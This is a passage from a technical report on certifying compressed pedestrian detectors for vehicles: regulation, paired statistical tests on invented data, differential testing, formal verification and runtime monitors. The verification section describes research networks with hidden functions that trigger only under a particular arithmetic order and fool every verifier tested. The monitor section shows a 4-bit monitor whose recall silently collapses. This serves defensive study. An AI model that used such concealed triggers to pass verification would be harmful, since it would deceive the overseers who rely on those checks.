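The manufacturer must then assess whether the update affects the characteristics for which the vehicle has approval. If it does, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval. The manufacturer makes the first judgement itself, and decision flips matter at this step. One engineer could argue that nothing relevant has changed because mAP is unchanged, while another could cite Rane's finding that new calibration images alone can change a few percent of a network's answers. The regulation does not specify which argument is correct.

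The UN working party amended the rules on software updates in September 2026, and a new series of Regulation No. 156 requires an identification number for approved software when manufacturers update cars after registration (GlobalAutoRegs). The number helps investigators find out which version a car was running. In May, the drafting group for automated driving had listed "system updates and thresholds" for later work, so regulators probably haven't settled how large a change must be before an authority reassesses it.

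Under the AI Act, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Later model conversions therefore do not count as substantial modifications if the provider described them in its original documentation, along with the tests each must pass, and they stay within that plan. A provider that did not plan for them would have to show each time that compliance was unaffected.

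| Rules | Must tests use the deployed network? | Is a new conversion after release a change? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | On the target hardware, or with an analysis of the differences | Yes, with an analysis of its effect on safety |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Covers testing the integrated system as well as the network | Probably, under its clause on re-validation and re-deployment |
| R185 with Regulation No. 156 | Yes on track and road, open in simulation | Yes, a software update. Reassessment depends on its effect |
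| US federal law | No evidence required before sale | No approval to repeat, but defect law still applies |
| EU AI Act | Accuracy is that of the system sold | Only if unforeseen and if it affects compliance or purpose |
| EN 50716 | Requires tests of software and hardware together | Yes, with a return to the relevant stage of development |

A change of chip is harder to classify. Shin found that one INT8 file can produce different answers on different processors. If a manufacturer replaces the computer in next year's cars but keeps the file, a system that tracks software versions would register no change. The hardware is different, so under the usual terms of UN approvals the manufacturer has to notify the authority of a modified vehicle type, and the authority decides whether more tests are necessary. It can judge this properly only if someone has told it that the same network may give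 different answers on the new chip.

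## How can a compressed model be checked before and after release?

Engineers need to measure how much a new chip or model conversion changes a detector's output before they can report the change to an authority. The easiest way is to run the original and deployed networks on the same recordings and compare their detections of each person. Engineers can then search for images on which the two networks disagree, try to prove limits on the disagreement, and continue monitoring once the vehicles are on the road.

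### The same pedestrians, two models

The team replays recorded encounters, in which people have labelled every pedestrian, through both the full-precision model and the converted file. The converted file should run on the vehicle's chip at the confidence threshold planned for release. Rane's probe set of close decisions is a useful quick check beforehand, because a badly broken conversion will fail it and the team can skip the long replay.

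As a made-up example, suppose the recordings contain 10,000 pedestrians, and a pedestrian counts as found if the model detects them in time for the car to stop.

| | INT8 found | INT8 missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original found | 9,110 | 90 | 9,200 |
| Original missed | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 9,170 | 830 | 10,000 |

Recall is 92.0% for the original model and 91.7% for the INT8 version. An engineer with only these two figures might treat them as results from two unrelated samples. The standard error of the difference would then be about 0.39 points, and a gap of at least 0.3 points would arise by chance about 44% of the time. The engineer would probably conclude that nothing had changed, without knowing that the INT8 version misses 90 people whom the original detected.

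McNemar's test uses only the pedestrians whose result changed. If conversion had no overall effect on recall, each of these 150 people would be as likely to be newly missed as newly found, like the toss of a coin. In 150 tosses the expected number of heads is 75, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so 90 is 2.45 standard deviations too many. McNemar's statistic is the square of that figure, and engineers can calculate it directly from the newly missed (*b*) and the newly found (*c*):

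(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 30² / 150 = 6.0

A split at least as uneven as 90 to 60 would occur by chance about 1.8% of the time. The 95% interval for the loss in recall is 0.06 to 0.54 points.

The test detects only an imbalance between losses and gains. With 90 of each, the statistic would be zero although 180 results had changed, so a test report should give both counts. A high p-value also doesn't show that the models are equally good. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about vendors who advertise "negligible degradation", which is a claim of equivalence. In one of its examples, showing that two models are equal to within two points would take 2,730 test items, nearly three times as many as the evaluation had used. A detector team should decide beforehand how large a loss it can accept. If the limit is 0.5 points, the example above fails because the interval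 reaches 0.54.

Counting frames instead of people would inflate McNemar's statistic. If each pedestrian appeared in 30 frames and the results in all 30 changed together, the statistic would rise from 6 to 180 without any new information. False alarms need a separate comparison because they don't correspond to any labelled person.

### Where the losses fall

The team should then repeat the test separately by distance, light and type of road user, using groups it chose before seeing the results. Here are the same 10,000 invented pedestrians, divided first by light and distance and then by age.

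| Group | Pedestrians | Newly missed | Newly found | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, up to 30 m | 5,000 | 15 | 21 | 0.4 |
| Day, beyond 30 m | 2,500 | 25 | 22 | 0.8 |
| Night, up to 30 m | 1,500 | 14 | 11 | 0.7 |
| Night, beyond 30 m | 1,000 | 36 | 6 | 0.000003 |
| Adults | 9,200 | 70 | 55 | 0.2 |
| Children | 800 | 20 | 5 | 0.004 |

The entire net loss of 30 detections comes from distant pedestrians at night, whose recall fell by 3 points, ten times the overall drop. Recall fell by 1.9 points for children and 0.2 for adults. With six groups, a cautious team would divide the usual 5% significance threshold by six and require a p-value below about 0.8%. The drops for distant pedestrians at night and for children both meet this threshold.

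Rare groups are harder to test. Five newly missed wheelchair users and none newly found would still give a probability of 6%, so the test cannot reach the 5% level with fewer than six changed results. A random sample of city driving may contain hardly any wheelchair users, in which case the team would have to stage encounters or collect targeted recordings. Separate results for cyclists and motorcyclists also matter because the class that quantisation harms most differs between detectors.

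### Searching for disagreements

Recorded encounters contain only scenes that somebody filmed, whereas differential testing creates new inputs and looks for any that make two programs disagree when they should agree. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to compressed networks with a program called DFLARE. DFLARE treats the original and compressed models as black boxes because software for compressed models usually returns only the final output, and integer networks have no gradients to guide a search.

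DFLARE starts from an image that both models label the same way, and repeats these steps:

1. Alter the image with one of six operations, which change random pixels, add noise or blur the picture.
2. Stop if the two models now give different labels.
3. Otherwise, calculate a fitness score for the altered image. If it is at least as high as the best so far, continue from the altered image, and if not, go back to the previous best.
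4. Choose the next operation, favouring those that have raised the fitness most often.

The fitness score is the gap between the probabilities that the two models give to their shared top label, divided by 0.001, plus a bonus of 1 if the models' outputs are unlike any pair the search has already seen. The bonus can therefore change the ranking of two alterations only when their gaps are within 0.001 of each other. This keeps the search moving when many alterations have almost the same effect.

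In the fourth step, DFLARE ranks the operations by their success so far and draws one at random. It always accepts an operation that ranks at least as high as the last one used. It accepts one ranked three places lower with probability (5/6)³, or about 58%, and draws again after a rejection.

Tian and colleagues tested DFLARE on 21 pairs of original and compressed image classifiers, with compression by quantisation, pruning or distillation. For each pair, they used 500 starting images, and DFLARE always found an input on which the two models disagreed, after an average of about 25 runs of both models and half a second. An earlier program, DiffChaser, needed about 3,640 runs, and on the three largest networks it succeeded within three minutes for only 12% to 21% of the starting images. Most of DFLARE's advantage came from its fitness score. Without the score's bonus for new outputs, the success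 rate fell to 83%, while choosing the operations at random required only 5% more runs.

If the search has a 100% success rate and can find a disagreement near any photograph, finding one also does not show how often the car will meet such an image. A real camera may never produce DFLARE's noisy pixels. The effort needed to find a disagreement is more informative. Tian and colleagues made 13 versions of one classifier by pruning a different layer in each. All 13 had almost the same accuracy, between 86.24% and 86.37%, but disagreements were much harder to find when the pruned layer was near the end of the network. They recommend releasing a version pruned there.

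The method would need adapting for a road detector, because the compressed model can differ from the original by dropping a box as well as by changing a label. The fitness score could measure how close the confidence for a particular pedestrian has come to the detection threshold in one model but not in the other.

*Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search to two versions of a language model that run in different number formats. Its program uses gradients from both versions to adjust text at the end of a prompt until their behaviour differs, then traces the difference to particular layers. This tracing would help an engineer decide which layers to keep in floating point.

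The other approach estimates how often two models disagree. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds that rate as the rule of three does, but can also allow for a few disagreements. It tests random inputs until there is enough evidence that the disagreement rate is below a chosen limit, or clearly above it. If it reaches a maximum number of trials first, it returns no verdict. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, its confidence bounds stay valid even though it checks the evidence repeatedly.

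Li and colleagues applied this to networks optimised by two compilers, one of them TensorRT, with a limit of one disagreement in 1,000. Of 840 combinations of starting image and compiler, 817 passed, 4 failed and 19 gave no verdict. Each verdict covers only small random changes to one image, so it does not establish how often the networks disagree in traffic. The procedure also accepts random draws from a fixed collection, so a team could use road recordings to bound how often a converted detector differs from its original on that kind of road.

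### What can be proved

Formal verification aims for a stronger result, a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range. A typical proof shows that changing pixels by up to one brightness level each cannot alter the label of a given picture, or that the outputs of the original and quantised networks never differ by more than a certain amount.

Most verification programs treat a network as a formula over real numbers, which is not what the chip computes. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give a small example. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network computes

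ReLU(2*x* − 3*y*) + ReLU(*x* + 4*y*)

and its output must never fall below 2.7. For *x* = 0.749 and *y* = 0.498, exact arithmetic gives 0.004 + 2.741 = 2.745, which is safe. With six binary digits after the point, every number must be a multiple of 1/64. Rounding both inputs down gives 0.734 and 0.484, and the output falls to about 2.69, which breaks the rule. Rounding them to the nearest multiple gives 0.75 and 0.5, and an output of 2.75, which satisfies it. A proof therefore has to model the chip's way of rounding as well as its number of bits.

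Floating-point networks have a similar gap. In FP32, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which the chip adds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with a hidden function that switches on only under a particular order of addition or number format. Every verifier they tested approved behaviour that the deployed network did not have. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown that rounding error can invalidate a verifier's guarantee, and suggested quantised networks as one remedy. Integer sums are the same in any order, so a proof about the integer network is easier to apply to the deployed one. The proof would still fail on a chip that rescales the total differently, and Shin's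 processors diverged at this rescaling step.

Quantised networks are hard to verify partly because rounding breaks the method that works for networks that use real numbers. Verification programs handle ordinary ReLU efficiently because it consists of two straight lines, but the 8-bit version is a staircase with up to 256 flat steps.

The theoretical difficulty of verifying a quantised network depends on how the problem is stated. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proved that verifying a network already converted to INT8 is NP-complete, the same as for real-valued networks. The problem is in the class NP because a proposed solution, an input that breaks the safety rule, can be checked by running the network once. No known method avoids exponential running time on the worst NP-complete cases, but quantisation does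 not move this problem into a harder class. The common description of the problem as PSPACE-complete is therefore too broad.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers believe that it is larger than NP. Verification becomes PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is in PSPACE and at least as hard as every other problem there, if the number of bits is part of the input and the safety rule can refer to individual bits. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved the hardness part in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*. Their construction relies on very wide numbers. Writing the width 1,024 takes only 11 binary digits, but a number that wide can hold a truth table with 1,024 rows. A short input can therefore have a counterexample that takes exponential time just to read.

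Alsmann and colleagues proved the other half for integer-like formats and for floating-point formats with a fixed exponent size. A program needs little memory because it can read the huge numbers one bit at a time and remember only the carries. The exact difficulty for floating-point formats in general is still open. An INT8 detector meets neither condition, because its width is fixed at eight bits and the rules concern scores and boxes.

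The practical obstacle to verification is network size. Henzinger and colleagues verified a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters that reads handwritten digits. They got a definite result for all 99 test images when each pixel could change by one level, and for 54 of 97 when it could change by up to four. Sena and colleagues verified networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. Karjol and Hanna's smaller road detector has 11.2 million parameters, over 200 times as many as the digit reader.

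Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, prove limits on how far a quantised network's outputs can differ from the original's. They pass a geometric shape containing every possible input through both networks, enlarge it wherever rounding or clipping occurs, and subtract the results. Their test networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, and the more precise of their two methods takes about 0.4 seconds per case. When they let the inputs vary almost nine times as much, the proved error range became about 500 times as wide. With these wider inputs, the range barely depended on whether the network had 6, 8 or 10 bits, so it mostly reflected how much the method overestimates the error.

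Statistical certification can be applied to larger networks. *ARQ* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) certified quantised versions of ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 by randomised smoothing, in which the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and at least a share *p* of copies receive that answer, no alteration to the image smaller than *R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) can change the most common answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is 0.32. An alteration of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a typical input image, changes each by about a fifth of a grey level.

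The certificate also applies to the vote over many runs of the network, not to a single run. One image may need thousands of runs, too many for a car to complete 30 times a second. For now, verification suits small networks with a few well-defined inputs, such as one that chooses how hard to brake. A pedestrian detector is far too large to verify, and nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

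### Monitors, and monitoring the monitor

No test before release covers every road, so vehicles also carry software that looks for signs of failing perception. An input monitor checks whether the image is too dark, blurred or unfamiliar to trust, as Tesla's degradation software is supposed to do. An introspection monitor uses the detector's internal activations or scores to predict when the detector is likely to be wrong. A consistency monitor compares the detector's output with the previous frame, another sensor or a map. Across the fleet, the manufacturer can count events such as late first detections of pedestrians.

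Conversion can disrupt these monitors. An introspection monitor trained on the original model's activations will receive rounded and clipped ones, and a monitor that warns about low scores may warn constantly if conversion has lowered all of them. INT8 also allows a new kind of monitor, which counts the activations at the ends of the integer range. A sudden rise in that count would suggest a scene outside the range that the calibration images covered.

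The monitor may itself be a compressed network. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) propose using a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text, as an additional check. Once or twice a second, the model would label the last five seconds of video "Normal" or "Anomaly", and if it detected an anomaly, a fail-safe system would take control. They tested three number formats on clips made for practising the UK's hazard perception test: BF16 (a 16-bit floating-point format), INT8, and NF4, which stores each weight in four bits.

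| | BF16 | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected, of 66 | 51 | 50 | 7 |
| False alarms, of 180 normal windows | 84 | 81 | 18 |
| Recall | 77.3% | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 60.6% | 68.7% |

The NF4 monitor's accuracy rose while its recall fell sharply, because it labeled 90% of the video windows "Normal" and most of them were normal. A monitor that always answered "Normal" would have reached 73% accuracy. In service, a monitor like the NF4 one would raise few alarms, which would look reassuring.

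A test on still photographs would have missed NF4's collapse on video. On 2,162 images of damaged and undamaged roads, NF4 had slightly higher recall than INT8, 47.0% against 45.1%, and was faster. Runwal and colleagues attribute the collapse to video and rule out NF4 for video, but their tests do not isolate the cause, because the video version could answer in only three tokens (word fragments), while the successful test on photographs used a long, structured prompt. When they shortened that prompt, NF4's recall on photographs fell to 5.7%.

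Even the BF16 monitor raised an alarm in 47% of normal windows. Runwal and colleagues say that the system meets their precision goal of 80%, but the 82.8% they cite comes from NF4 on photographs. The best precision on video was 38%. The half-second response time in their summary is for another 4-bit format, NVFP4, which their accuracy tables don't include. A team would have to test the monitor with the exact number format, prompt and kind of input that the car will use, and make the same paired comparison as for the detector.

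After release, cars can upload a random sample of recordings to the manufacturer's servers, where the team can run both the original and compressed models on them. McNemar's test needs only the pedestrians whom one model detects and the other misses, so in the example of 10,000 people, reviewers would have to examine only about 150. This check would not reveal people whom both models miss, but it would show whether the effect of conversion was growing as the seasons, roads or cameras changed.

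### A safety argument for an INT8 pedestrian detector

A safety case has to use such evidence to support an argument, and ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the developer to choose the numbers in that argument. For example, a team might claim that, on lit roads at up to 50 km/h, its INT8 detector finds a pedestrian too late for the vehicle to stop in fewer than 1 in 500 encounters.

| Step | Evidence (invented) | Conclusion |
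|---|---|---|
| The original detector is good enough | 30,000 recorded encounters, no late detection | At most 1 late detection in 10,000, by the rule of three |
| Conversion adds few late detections | 3,000 of those encounters replayed through the INT8 file on the car's chip, none newly late | At most 1 newly late in 1,000 |
| Together they meet the claim | Sum of the two limits | At most 1.1 in 1,000, below 1 in 500 |
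| The car runs what the team tested | File identifier and chip version checked in every vehicle | The limits apply to the cars sold |
| The car knows when it leaves lit roads | Monitor tested in its deployed form | The claim's conditions hold when the system is active |

Each limit has 95% confidence, so the two hold together with at least 90% confidence. The replay is smaller than the original's record because the team in this example kept the raw images from only 3,000 encounters, and it contributes 1.0 of the total 1.10 in 1,000. Doubling the original's record would lower the total only to 1.05 in 1,000, while doubling the replay would lower it to 0.6. At ten encounters an hour, a rate at the limit of 1.1 in 1,000 would still mean a late detection about every 90 hours. That might be acceptable for emergency braking that backs up an attentive driver, but not for a driverless taxi.

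The replay is the weakest step because it contains few unusual cases. The limit of 1 in 1,000 holds only if the 3,000 encounters resemble those the car will meet, and conversion does the most damage to unusual inputs, which are scarce in any such sample. If 30 of the encounters involve someone in a wheelchair and all 30 results are clean, conversion could still make the detector late for one wheelchair user in ten. The team can restrict the car to lit roads, but the car will still meet wheelchair users there. Before claiming the 1 in 1,000 limit for them, the team would need about 3,000 encounters with wheelchair users alone, or it would have to make a weaker claim for them that it is willing to defend.
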